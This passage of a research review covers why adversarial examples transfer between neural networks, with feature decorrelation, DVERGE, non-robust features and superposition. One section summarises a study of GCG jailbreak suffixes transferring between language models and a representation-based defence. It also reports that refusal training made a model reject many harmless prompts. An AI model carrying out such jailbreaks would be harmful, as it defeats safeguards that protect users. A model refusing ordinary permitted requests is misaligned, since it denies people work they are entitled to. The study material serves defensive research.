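Suppose N images pass through both networks, and each network produces M features per image. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the resulting N × M matrices, and let Z be Z₁ with an extra column of ones, which allows for the constant shift. Linear regression chooses the weights W that make ‖Z₂ − ZW‖², the sum of the squared errors, as small as possible. At the minimum the errors are perpendicular to every column of Z, so Zᵀ(Z₂ − ZW) = 0, which gives

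W = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀZ₂

Let SS_res be the sum of squared errors that remains, and let SS_tot be the sum of the squared differences between the second network's features and their means. Then

R² = 1 − SS_res/SS_tot

R² is 1 if an affine map reproduces the second network's features exactly, and 0 if the regression does no better than predicting each feature's mean.

Uncentered features and too few images can both inflate the result. The 2021 formula defines SS_tot as the sum of the squared features, without subtracting their means. A feature with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 has an average square of 10, so a regression that always predicted 3 would score 0.9 without using the first network. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* (Wiedeman and Wang, 2024) does subtract the means. With few images, R² can be high even for unrelated features. Its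 expected value is then about M/(N − 1) for M features and N images, which is 0.5 for 64 features and 129 images. Wiedeman and Wang acknowledge that the regression needs a sufficiently large batch. A value of 0.975 is strong evidence only if there were many more images than features and the features varied substantially around their means.

To break the correlation, Wiedeman and Wang trained two networks in parallel and added a correlation loss to their ordinary classification losses:

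L_R = log(SS_tot + κ) − log(SS_res + κ)

The constant κ = 0.001 keeps the logarithms finite. If κ is negligible,

L_R ≈ −log(SS_res/SS_tot) = −log(1 − R²)

For illustration, Wiedeman and Wang reduced each network's features to one dimension, the direction in which they vary most. R² was 0.991 for an ordinary pair of networks and 0.605 for a pair trained with the correlation loss. For these one-dimensional features, the loss would be about 4.7 and 0.93, respectively, and its slope with respect to R², 1/(1 − R²), falls from 111 to 2.5. Training therefore pushes nearly identical features apart much more strongly than moderately different ones.

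An R² of 0.605 still means a correlation of 0.78 between the two networks' main directions. Some correlation is unavoidable because both networks predict the same labels. If two features each have a correlation of ρ with the label, their correlation with each other is at least 2ρ² − 1. For ρ = 0.9 this is 0.62, so R² is at least 0.38.

### Transfer between decorrelated classifiers

With the correlation loss weighted at 0.05, FGSM examples transferred between the convolutional MNIST networks significantly less often at all three perturbation limits (0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1). The networks lost little accuracy on ordinary images. In the first version of the study, accuracy fell from 97% to 94.9%. In the revised version, it rose from 94.5% to 95.4% for convolutional pairs and fell from 98.2% to 96.2% for fully connected pairs.

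Larger perturbations still transferred more often than smaller ones, and Wiedeman and Wang say that many of the strongest attacks continued to transfer. Two linear classifiers with equal margins would behave the same way. If their gradient alignment is c, fooling the target takes a step 1/c times as long as fooling the source. If decorrelation lowered c from 0.9 to 0.3, the required step would grow from 1.1 to 3.3 times the source's. Small perturbations would stop transferring, but a large enough one would still fool both models.

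The 2021 abstract states that the loss "can drastically reduce" transfer, but the abstract of the journal version, *Disrupting adversarial transferability in deep neural networks* (2022), omits "drastically".

### The dual-neck autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input to a short code and then reconstructs the input from it. Wiedeman and Wang built one with two codes, the dual-neck autoencoder, to find out whether decorrelation works when two models share most of their layers. A shared encoder partly compresses the image, and two separate modules compress it further, each into its own code. Each module then partly expands its code, and a shared decoder turns the two results into two reconstructions. The training loss is

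E₁² + E₂² + λL_R

where E₁ and E₂ are the mean squared errors of the reconstructions and L_R compares the two codes. Squaring the errors discourages training from improving one reconstruction at the expense of the other.

A separately trained classifier then labelled both reconstructions. The attacks followed the gradient through the classifier and one of the two paths, with per-pixel limits of up to 0.15 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Without the correlation loss, the classifier nearly always got both reconstructions right or both wrong. With a weight of 0.05 on that loss, it got exactly one right for a substantial share of images. In examples from MNIST, the attacked path produced the wrong digit while the other still produced the right one.

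If the paths fail separately, a system can try to pick the better reconstruction. Wiedeman and Wang chose the one closer to the altered input. On MNIST, this rule gave higher accuracy under attack with the correlation loss than without it, and the advantage grew with perturbation size. On unaltered images, the decorrelated autoencoder was slightly less accurate, and loss weights above 0.1 severely reduced accuracy. Results were generally worse on CIFAR-10, whose images are harder to compress.

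The shared classifier makes the results harder to interpret. A perturbation that survives reconstruction could fool the classifier through both paths, however different the codes were. Wiedeman and Wang observed that attacks generally took effect inside the autoencoder, but they allow that some faithful reconstructions may still have misled the classifier. The two paths also have the same encoder and decoder, so their near-perfect agreement without the correlation loss is less surprising than it would be for separate networks.

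### DVERGE and training against transfer directly

*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) lowers transfer between the networks in an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged, by training directly for low transfer. It builds on the non-robust features account and tries to make each network rely on different brittle patterns.

The method starts with two unrelated training images, x with label y and x_s with label y_s. For network i, it looks for an image z that resembles x_s but produces nearly the same activations as x in a hidden layer fᵢ:

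minimise ‖fᵢ(z) − fᵢ(x)‖², with no pixel of z more than ε away from x_s

Network i will then tend to assign z to class y, although a person would see x_s. If network j also assigns z to class y, the two networks share a weakness. Yang and colleagues therefore measure the diversity of two networks by each network's loss on the other's images, with y as the label. A high loss means the networks share few weaknesses.

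Diversity has no upper limit, so maximising it could make training diverge. Each network instead learns to label the other networks' images as y_s, the class a person would see in them. It can do this by using different features from the others, including different non-robust ones, so it does not have to give up non-robust features altogether.

Yang and colleagues trained three ResNet-20 networks in this way on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 50 steps of PGD that changed each pixel by at most 0.03. Of the examples that fooled one network, only 3% to 6% fooled another. Transfer rates were 60% to 70% with ADP, an earlier method that makes the networks' probabilities for the wrong classes differ. Another method, GAL, trains the networks' gradients to point in different directions, but more than 80% of examples transferred between two of its three networks. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues had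 also found frequent transfer between networks with nearly perpendicular gradients.

In the revised version of their study, Wiedeman and Wang combined the correlation loss with DVERGE. They first trained some pairs of networks ordinarily and others with the correlation loss, then trained all of them with DVERGE for ten epochs. A decorrelated pair should have fewer shared features for DVERGE to remove.

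The drop in transfer under the correlation loss supports Wiedeman and Wang's account more strongly than low transfer under DVERGE would. DVERGE in effect trains each network to resist adversarial examples made on the others, so it is trained directly for low transfer. Its success shows that accurate networks with few shared weaknesses are possible on CIFAR-10, but doesn't explain why ordinary networks share so many. The correlation loss uses only unaltered images, so Wiedeman and Wang's prediction that it would reduce transfer could have failed.

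### Whether the correlation causes transfer

The correlation loss may also have changed something else that affects transfer. For example, if it gave the networks larger margins or smaller gradients, each would be harder to fool with any attack. To test this, one could attack each decorrelated network directly and measure how large a perturbation it withstands.

A more basic difficulty is that R² measures how features vary together across data, while an attack depends on how they respond to a chosen perturbation. Suppose an input consists of three numbers, s, p and q, where s equals the label (+1 or −1) and p and q are independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.005. One network uses the feature s + 10p, another uses s + 10q, and both predict the feature's sign. The noise hardly affects either feature on ordinary data, so R² is 0.995. But the gradients, (1, 10, 0) and (1, 0, 10), have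 a cosine of only 0.01. A step of length 0.2 against the first network's gradient moves its feature from about 1 to −1 but moves the second network's feature only from about 1 to 0.98, so the attack changes the first network's prediction and not the second's.

Computing R² on adversarial examples may not reveal the problem. If the attack alters every input in this way, the first feature is close to −s and the second is still close to s. A regression fitted to the altered inputs reverses the sign of its weight, and R² stays at 0.995. Wiedeman and Wang apparently fitted a new regression to each batch, so the high correlation they found on adversarial examples does not show that both networks responded to the attack in the same way. A stricter test would fit the regression on unaltered images and use it to predict how an attack on the source moves the target's features.

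Low correlation does not guarantee low transfer either. Suppose one network's features are (s, p) and another's are (s, q), where s, p and q are now unrelated and each have a variance of 1. R² is then 0.5. If both readouts use only s, the networks give identical answers and every adversarial example transfers. Training could therefore lower the correlation loss just by adding features that the readout ignores. Transfer did fall in the experiments, so training must have done more than add ignored features.

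Wiedeman and Wang leave open whether transfer falls because the networks' features are less linearly correlated or because the networks share less information of any kind. Features can share information without being linearly correlated. If a feature t is distributed symmetrically around zero, t and t² are uncorrelated, though t determines t² completely. A perturbation that moves t from 1 to 0.5 also moves t² from 1 to 0.25. If removing the linear correlation is enough, deeper networks could in principle keep the same information in nonlinearly related forms and lose no accuracy. But if transfer falls only because the networks share less information, some loss of accuracy is inevitable, since two compressed codes of the same image then have to divide the useful information between them.

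### Heartbeat recordings

The classifier experiments used only small networks on MNIST. In 2024, Wiedeman and Wang applied decorrelation to ensembles that classify electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). They used two public datasets, PhysioNet 2017 (one channel, four classes) and CPSC 2018 (12 channels, nine classes). To make the method practical, they decorrelated only the last hidden layer and compressed its features with random projections. This added about 10 minutes to each network's training time of nearly six hours.

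The attacks had access to every network in the ensemble. The table shows the ensembles' accuracy under PGD, with the perturbation limit given on each collection's own scale.

| Recordings and PGD limit | Ordinary ensemble | Decorrelated ensemble | DVERGE ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet, unaltered | 83.8% | 84.4% | 84.2% |
| PhysioNet, 10 | 66.8% | 68.2% | 61.4% |
| PhysioNet, 50 | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.1% |
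| PhysioNet, 100 | 0.8% | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| CPSC, unaltered | 80.3% | 79.7% | 77.9% |
| CPSC, 0.025 | 33.0% | 28.8% | 38.3% |
| CPSC, 0.05 | 13.5% | 13.3% | 17.7% |

Decorrelation helped on PhysioNet, mainly at a limit of 50, but not on CPSC. The attacker in these tests could see all the networks and look for a perturbation that fooled them together, so the results do not measure transfer. DVERGE's weak results therefore do not contradict its low transfer rates on CIFAR-10.

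Disagreement among the networks comes closer to measuring transfer. Wiedeman and Wang treated an ensemble as uncertain when its networks' predictions differed, and scored how reliably it was uncertain when it was wrong. On PhysioNet with a limit of 50, decorrelation raised this score from 15.9 to 43.7 out of 100, so the networks disagreed much more often on examples that fooled the ensemble. On CPSC with a limit of 0.05, the score rose only from 27.1 to 29.8.

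Wiedeman and Wang suspect that CPSC has too many classes for the size of the last hidden layer, because features from different networks can be uncorrelated only in directions that aren't needed to separate the classes. Separating four classes takes up to three directions, and separating nine takes up to eight. If a layer used 16 directions equally, three would account for 19% of the variation and eight for half. A larger hidden layer would test this explanation, but Wiedeman and Wang did not try one. They also suggest that high-dimensional inputs give the networks more weak points in common.

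### Tests on larger networks

Studies of larger networks have mostly measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, CKA uses a table of how similar the representations of every pair of inputs are. It then compares the two tables, and is 1 if they have the same pattern. Rotating a representation or scaling it uniformly leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching it in one direction does not. If two networks have the same two unrelated features, but the first feature is 10 times as large in one network, R² is 1 but CKA is only 0.71. So a low CKA doesn't rule out Wiedeman and Wang's affine map.

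*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* compared 20 convolutional ImageNet networks in January 2025 and found no consistent correlation between CKA and transfer. However, the similarity scores, averaged over layers, had a standard deviation of only 0.05, so a correlation would have been hard to detect. A decision tree predicted transfer with over 90% accuracy for some kinds of attack. But the success rates of those attacks typically differed by only about three percentage points between networks, so predicting the average every time would also have come close. The tree's inputs also included each network's number of layers, which could often have identified the network. For both reasons, the tree's accuracy is weak evidence that similarity matters for transfer.

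Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on language models in *AnchorRep*. They studied jailbreaks, prompts that make a model give a harmful answer it should refuse. The attack, GCG, uses a source model's gradients to find a string of text that produces such an answer when added to a request. Jailbreaking a model differs from making it misclassify a slightly altered image, but the attacker again relies on transfer.

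Among models of the same family, more similar pairs had higher transfer rates. The rank correlation was 0.91 for CKA and 0.72 for variance explained (R²). Across families, more similar pairs had lower transfer rates, with correlations of −0.34 for CKA and −0.51 for variance explained. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern. Wiedeman and Wang's account predicts a positive correlation both within and across families.

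Shared ancestry could explain the positive relation within families. Models fine-tuned from the same original have similar representations, but they also share a vocabulary and many nearly identical weights. Differences between targets may obscure any relation across families. GCG prompts succeeded against Mistral-7B in 36.6% of cases but against Llama-3-8B in only 2.5%. Comparing several sources on one target avoids this problem. Mistral-7B was vulnerable to 45 of 100 prompts from Zephyr-7B, its own fine-tuned derivative, and to 47 of 100 from Qwen-1.5-7B, which belongs to another family.

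Like Wiedeman and Wang, Wertheizer and colleagues intervened on similarity. They added CKA to the training loss of Mistral-7B to make it represent harmful prompts differently from a fixed second model. Other terms in the loss encouraged refusals and preserved normal behaviour on harmless prompts. The table shows the results of changing only the weight of the CKA term.

| Weight of the CKA term | CKA on harmful prompts | Transferred attacks that succeeded | Change in refusals of harmless prompts |
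|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.0% | +32.4 points |
| 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.0% | +76.4 points |
| 0.7 (chosen) | 0.28 | 1.1% | +4.1 points |
| 1.4 | 0.20 | 0.5% | +49.0 points |

Wertheizer and colleagues describe lowering CKA as the core of the defence, but transferred attacks also failed completely against the model trained without the CKA term. That model refused far more harmless prompts, so the training that encouraged refusals was probably enough to stop the attacks. The CKA term, at the chosen weight, seems to have limited these unnecessary refusals. The experiment therefore does not show that lower similarity reduced transfer.

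Wiedeman and Wang also predicted in 2021 that adversarial examples would transfer less between convolutional networks and vision transformers, because the two architectures extract different features. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the iterated attack on ResNet-50 fooled a vision transformer far less often than the convolutional VGG-16, which fits this prediction. However, the two targets also differ in how easy they are to fool. Measuring R² for many pairs of large image networks, with the target held fixed, would test the account much more directly.

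## Whether brittle features belong to the data or to the network

Wiedeman and Wang measured how closely the features of two networks agree, but did not establish where the agreement comes from. If brittle features are patterns in the data, any network that learns the task well is likely to use them. Two networks should then share most of their weaknesses, and failed transfer needs a special explanation. If brittleness instead comes from the way each network computes, two networks have no obvious reason to be weak in the same directions, so we need to explain why transfer succeeds rather than why it fails.

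In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues attributed adversarial vulnerability directly to models' sensitivity to patterns that generalise well, which places the brittle features in the data. Later that year, the online journal *Distill* published several responses, one of which constructed a different kind of adversarial example.

### Adversarial examples built not to transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, trained a ResNet-18, f, on CIFAR-10, along with ten more ResNet-18s, f₁ to f₁₀, that had different random starting weights. For an image x with correct class y and a chosen wrong class t, each step of his attack lowers

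L(f; x, t) + (1/10) Σ L(fᵢ; x, y)

Ordinary targeted PGD lowers only L(f; x, t). If planes usually appear against a blue sky, PGD may make a photograph of a dog slightly bluer so that f classifies it as a plane, and this change will also affect other networks that associate blue with planes. The added sum penalises any change that makes the ten other networks less confident that the image shows a dog, so the attack searches for a perturbation that fools only f.

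Nakkiran tested the examples on a newly trained ResNet-18 that the attack had not used. He also repeated the relabelling experiment, in which a new network trains on images perturbed towards the next class and labelled as that class. The last two columns of the table show how often this network predicted the correct class and the next class on unaltered test images.

| Limit and attack | Source gave the chosen class | New network gave the chosen class | After relabelled training: correct class | After relabelled training: next class |
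|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 per pixel, PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| 8/255 per pixel, Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Length 2.5, PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Length 2.5, Nakkiran's attack | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

PGD and Nakkiran's attack had the same size limits and nearly always fooled the source model, so the difference in transfer must come mainly from the direction of the perturbations. A new network trained on Nakkiran's examples did not generalise to the real classes, because it mostly learned to give each visible object the label after its correct one. He concluded that PGD finds features of the data, but that perturbations exploiting the quirks of a single network are also abundant.

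The training result is harder to interpret than the transfer result. The added sum rewards patterns that the ten networks associate with the correct class y, so the attack may strengthen y's non-robust features as well as avoid those of t. The new label is always the class after y, so a network trained on these images could learn to connect y's features with the wrong label. Random labels would remove this problem. If accuracy then stayed near 10%, the perturbations would probably contain no usable features of t.

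Nakkiran also trained a fragile network on data with no fragile pattern. Each image was all black or all white, with slight noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels were wrong. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 labels gave a different answer on almost every test image when pixels changed by 0.01. The network had been robust after one pass through the data and apparently became fragile by fitting the wrong labels. Networks that fit different wrong labels might be fragile in different directions, but Nakkiran did not test transfer on these images.

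### The reply to Nakkiran

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, counted Nakkiran's non-transferring examples as support for their account. A new network learned almost nothing from these examples, and they almost never transferred. This matched the trend between learning and transfer that the team had found earlier when comparing five architectures.

The team also conceded that adversarial examples can come from other sources, such as overfitting, and that the data need not be solely responsible. For instance, only certain architectures might be able to learn some brittle but useful features. This lets the data view explain why attacks fail to transfer between unlike models, but makes the view harder to test. If the only evidence that two networks use the same features is that attacks transfer between them, shared features cannot explain the transfer.

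One argument in the reply depends on the type of perturbation. Engstrom and colleagues reasoned that if PGD added only traces of brittle features, a network trained on the relabelled images would mostly follow the visible object. In their experiment, the network predicted the correct class more often than the next class. The same happened when Nakkiran limited the perturbation's length. But when he limited the change per pixel, the network predicted the next class 40.4% of the time and the correct class 23.7%.

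Eric Wallace suggested in the same discussion that the new network merely copies the old one, a process called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues answered that their experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network cannot be copying weights. They argued that it must be copying features, and that quirks of the old network would not help it classify unaltered images. But a perturbation can pass on a network's decisions without containing a pattern common to a whole class, as in the simple case that Kumano and colleagues later analysed.

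### Robust features in the relabelled data

Some of the accuracy after relabelled training comes from robust features. Engstrom and colleagues explain this with a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which a perturbation can change by only 0.1. If the labels t = ±1 are random, the product of feature and label averages 0. An attack towards t adds 0.1t to the feature and raises this average to 0.1, a weak correlation that a new network can learn from. If every label is reversed instead, the average is −1 before the attack and −0.9 after it, so the feature still points to the wrong class.

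In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured the effect on CIFAR-10. He took ten linear features from an adversarially trained linear model, whose robustness he could verify exactly, and trained a linear classifier on only these features using the relabelled images. On unaltered test images, the classifier scored 23.5% after training with random labels and 6.8% after training with the fixed order. Guessing would score 10%.

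Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but 88% matches the ImageNet result of Ilyas and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 result was 63.3%. The ten features account for about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 accuracy above chance (13.5 of 53.3 points), and nonlinear robust features might account for more. Goh found no leakage with the fixed order, so that version remains the better evidence that brittle features are useful.

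### Features that only one training method can use

Patterns that belong to the data might be expected to help any method that learns from the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with three methods that learn representations without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image and different representations to different images. Masked image modelling hides parts of an image and trains a network to fill them in. Diffusion models learn to remove noise.

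The training images came from a second procedure by Ilyas and colleagues. It starts with an unrelated image and changes the pixels until a chosen network gives it nearly the same representation as a given training image. The new image then gets that training image's label. If the chosen network is ordinary and the change is small, the new image still looks like the unrelated one, and mainly its non-robust features match the label. If the network is adversarially trained and the change is unrestricted, the visible content comes to match the label too.

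After each method had learned from these images, Li and colleagues trained a linear readout on its representation. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images, divided by the same method's accuracy after learning from the original dataset. Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Training images | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked image modelling | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
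| CIFAR-10, robust features | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust features | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 |
| Tiny ImageNet, robust features | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.691 | 0.861 |
| Tiny ImageNet, non-robust features | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.141 |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method and not real features of the images. The CIFAR-10 scores are low but well above chance. In another of their experiments, a classifier built on contrastive learning was 78.5% accurate on ordinary images, and 0.433 times that accuracy is about 34%.

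Training without labels also does little to make a model represent a faint pattern when visible content dominates every image. Supervised training finds the pattern because the pattern predicts the label. A low score for a method without labels could therefore mean that the method missed a pattern that is in the data.

A further experiment by Li and colleagues partly answers this objection. They also computed perturbations on the label-free models, and each method learned most from perturbations computed on a model trained the same way. On CIFAR-10, masked image modelling scored 32.8% with perturbations from a masked-image model but only 14.3% with perturbations from a contrastive model. Label-free methods can evidently learn from faint patterns, but the patterns they learn from differ by method.

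Adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks of three architectures, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. An attack's effect also depends on the loss it targets. Adversarial examples for the contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack, which pushed the representation away from its original value, lowered accuracy to 33.2%, and a direct attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%.

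The images with robust features also supported the data view. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on these images in the ordinary way, and it withstood PGD perturbations of length 0.25 on 48% of test images, compared with 4% after training on the originals. At length 0.5, it withstood them on 22%. Li and colleagues repeated the length-0.5 test with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. They reported 3.7% in their conference paper but 18.9% in a revised version, so most of the supervised result holds. Contrastive learning on robust images, however, gave almost no robustness. With a limit of 4/255 per pixel, its accuracy under attack was 0.2%, the same as after learning from ordinary images. Removing brittle patterns from the data therefore helps some training methods much more than others.

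### How overlapping features can make a network brittle

If brittleness comes from the network, something must explain why separately trained networks are often brittle in the same way. One proposal starts from superposition, a network's storing of more features than it has dimensions, so that the features overlap. Suppose that feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1 in the representation, which is then Σ aᵢvᵢ. The network reads feature j by multiplying the representation by vⱼ:

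vⱼ · Σ aᵢvᵢ = aⱼ + (sum over all other features i of aᵢ vᵢ · vⱼ)

The sum in brackets is interference from the other features. It is zero if all the directions are perpendicular, but two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions. A network can place three features there at 120° to each other, so the dot product of any two directions is cos 120° = −0.5. Raising feature 1 by 1 raises its own reading by 1 and lowers the readings of features 2 and 3 by 0.5 each. An attacker who lowers features 2 and 3 by 1 each therefore raises the reading of feature 1 by 1 without changing feature 1. Interference stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can change many of them together.

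These three readings still have the right order, because each difference between two readings is 1.5 times the true difference. With four features in two dimensions, the order can change. Suppose each feature is evidence for one class, and the network chooses the class with the highest reading. If the network stores class 1 opposite class 3 and class 2 opposite class 4, the readings for classes 1 and 2 are a₁ − a₃ and a₂ − a₄. For strengths (1, 0.5, 0, 0.2), these are 1 and 0.3, and the network correctly chooses class 1. An attacker who changes each strength by 0.2 can produce (0.8, 0.7, 0.2, 0). Class 1 still has the most evidence, but the readings are now 0.6 and 0.7, so the network chooses class 2.

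Another network might store class 1 opposite class 4 and class 2 opposite class 3. The attack leaves its readings for classes 1 and 2 at 0.8 and 0.5, so the example does not transfer. A network that stores class 1 opposite class 2 and class 3 opposite class 4 makes a different mistake and predicts class 3. All three networks use the same features of the data and differ only in how they arrange them.

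The example also fits the linear feature correlation account. If the four strengths are independent and have equal variance, linear regression predicts the second network's representation from the first's with an R² of only 0.5. The R² would be 1 if the two networks' arrangements were rotated copies of each other.

### Superposition and transfer in toy models

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks on a similar task. Each input contains evidence for k classes, the correct class is the one with the greatest total, and a linear layer compresses the input into m dimensions. Because the totals determine the correct class of any input, they could check that an attack left that class unchanged before counting it as successful. When m equalled k, the networks stored the classes in perpendicular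 directions, and none of 1,000 attacks produced an adversarial example. With m fixed, robustness fell as k increased.

PGD's perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the direction that the interference formula predicts. This agreement is weak evidence for superposition, because in a linear network the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, whether or not the features overlap.

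Stevinson and colleagues proved that rotating all of a network's feature directions together leaves the best attack unchanged, because the products vᵢ · vⱼ stay the same. Separately trained networks should therefore share adversarial examples if they learn the same arrangement of features up to rotation. They predicted that whether this happens depends on correlations in the data. Classes that are often active together would often interfere, so training would favor a particular arrangement. If classes are active independently, many arrangements work equally well, and the random starting weights determine which one a network learns.

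They tested this with seven classes in two dimensions, using 45 pairs of networks for each kind of data:

| Activity of the classes in the training data | Average transfer rate |
|---|---|
| Independent | 5% |
| In fixed pairs that are active together | 33% |
| In a circle, with neighbours often active together | 98% |

Different patterns in the data do not easily explain the 5% result. The networks were more than 95% accurate, and they all had to use the evidence for each class because the input contained no other useful information.

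Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Such networks store more features when each feature is active less often. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks, varying how often features were active from 10% to 100% of the time. Networks with more features per dimension were more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99 under one type of attack. Vulnerability dipped where the features formed opposite pairs, perhaps because each feature then interferes with only one other.

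Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. These experiments support a causal link between superposition and vulnerability in toy models, but they did not measure transfer.

### Evidence from trained image networks

Because researchers cannot directly count the features in a trained image network, Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a representation from a small number of learned features. Among ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the autoencoders reconstructed the representations of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. But these representations might instead be easier to reconstruct because they vary in fewer directions.

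In ResNet-18's last stage, PGD examples activated an average of 351 autoencoder features, compared with 126 for unaltered images and 128 for FGSM examples. An attack that exploits interference should activate extra features, but any attack that produces a very unusual representation might also do so.

Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer just before the readout of vision transformers. They used the overlap between the classes' readouts to predict how an attack from one class towards another would affect the scores of all the other classes. On CIFAR-10, the predictions correlated at 0.89 with the measured effects when the layer had two dimensions, but only at 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. The narrowest CIFAR-10 network was only 59% accurate, compared with 89% for the one with ten dimensions.

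The weak correlation at ten dimensions limits how much the overlap between readouts can explain. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have more than enough dimensions to separate ten classes, yet they are extremely vulnerable. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 classified no images correctly under a PGD attack of length 0.5. Strong weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, can reduce how many dimensions a network effectively uses, and Stevinson and colleagues found that the correlation then rises. Without strong weight decay, any harmful overlap would have to be among features in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues argue only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

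Networks with different starting weights developed similar patterns of overlap between their readouts, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 across four datasets. This fits the idea that the data determine these patterns and suggests that attacks should often transfer between such networks. However, the transfer rates of 5% to 98% come from the toy task.

### Separating the two views

Most of these results are consistent with either view. Gorton and Lewis suggest that relabelled training works because attacks combine useful features that interfere with one another. In the four-class example, if the starting class varies among the other three, the best attacks towards class 2 on average raise the evidence for class 2 and lower the evidence for class 4. A new network trained on the relabelled inputs can then learn to recognise real evidence for class 2, even though the first network's brittleness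 came from how it stored features. On this view, Nakkiran's attack finds overlaps peculiar to one network, and the label-free methods of Li and colleagues produce different arrangements of features.

A defender of the data view can reply that Nakkiran's perturbations contain no shared features and that some training methods cannot learn certain patterns. The 5% transfer rate is harder to explain. Ilyas and colleagues said that examples transfer to models that use the same features "in a similar way", which would cover this case, but the explanation then depends on how each network combines the features as well as on the data. The interference view also has trouble explaining transfer between quite different architectures, because the data would have to produce similar arrangements in all of them. So far, the evidence for such similarity in image networks mainly concerns the readouts.

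*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) combines the two views. It proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, leaving fewer features to store and so less superposition. The dropped features had more interference on average than the retained ones, which tended to form opposite pairs. A feature may be brittle partly because of the data and partly because of how the network stores it. Adversarial training changes both at once, so the two causes cannot be separated by studying its effects.

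A more direct experiment would fix the readout direction for each class before training. Researchers could train two groups of vision transformers with a narrow final layer on the same images. Models in the same group would share one arrangement of class directions, up to rotation, and the second group would use the same arrangement with the classes in different positions. If interference governs transfer, attacks should transfer much more often within a group than between groups, whereas they should transfer about as often in both cases if shared patterns in the images govern it. The experiment would test only overlap between classes, because nobody can yet fix the arrangement of features in earlier layers.

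The attacks that failed to transfer between groups could then provide a second test. Researchers would take ordinary PGD examples with randomly chosen target classes, keep those that fooled the source network but not the target network, label them with the wrong class the source predicted, and train a new network on them. Robust features can leak into such data, so the test would need a control that uses perturbations from an adversarially trained network. If the new network did clearly better than the control on unaltered images, the perturbations must have contained useful brittle patterns that the target network used differently or not at all. If it did no better, the weakness probably belonged to the source network alone.

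## Which properties of models predict or change transfer

Researchers can measure or alter simpler properties of a model, such as how steeply its loss rises, and see whether transfer changes, without having to control how the network arranges its features. Some of these tests can distinguish between the explanations, which predict different results.

### How much of the damage transfers

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, estimated how much an attack computed on one model raises the loss of another. Let g_S and g_T be the gradients of the source's and the target's loss at the same image. A small perturbation r raises the target's loss by about r · g_T. An attacker who sees only the source and may use perturbations of length ε chooses r = εg_S/‖g_S‖, because no other vector of that length has a larger product with g_S. The target's loss then rises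 by

r · g_T = ε · c · ‖g_T‖

where c is the cosine between g_S and g_T, the gradient alignment. A direct attack on the target has c = 1 and raises the loss by ε‖g_T‖, so c is the fraction of the direct damage that transfers. If ‖g_T‖ = 2, ε = 0.5 and c = 0.3, a direct attack raises the target's loss by 1 and the transferred attack by 0.3. The size of the source's gradient cancels out. For FGSM, which uses only the signs of g_S, the fraction is again about c if the entries of the two gradients jointly follow a normal distribution with mean zero.

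Whether the target errs also depends on its margin m. With the loss that Demontis and colleagues used, minus the signed score, the target errs once

ε > m/(c‖g_T‖)

For linear classifiers with weights of length 1, this is the threshold m/c. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten also multiplies its gradient and margin by ten but doesn't change its predictions, so a larger gradient implies greater vulnerability only if the margins are comparable. Demontis and colleagues therefore compare gradient sizes only between models that share a learning algorithm. In their tests, a weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable model.

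Their third quantity is the variability of the source's loss, meaning its variance at a given input when the source learns from different samples of the same data:

V = E[L_S²] − E[L_S]²

If the loss changes greatly from sample to sample, a perturbation that raises it may exploit an accident of one sample. A simple model shows the effect on alignment. Suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a part common to both models and a random part, with all these parts perpendicular to one another. If the random part is σ_S times as long as the common part in the source and σ_T times as long in the target, then

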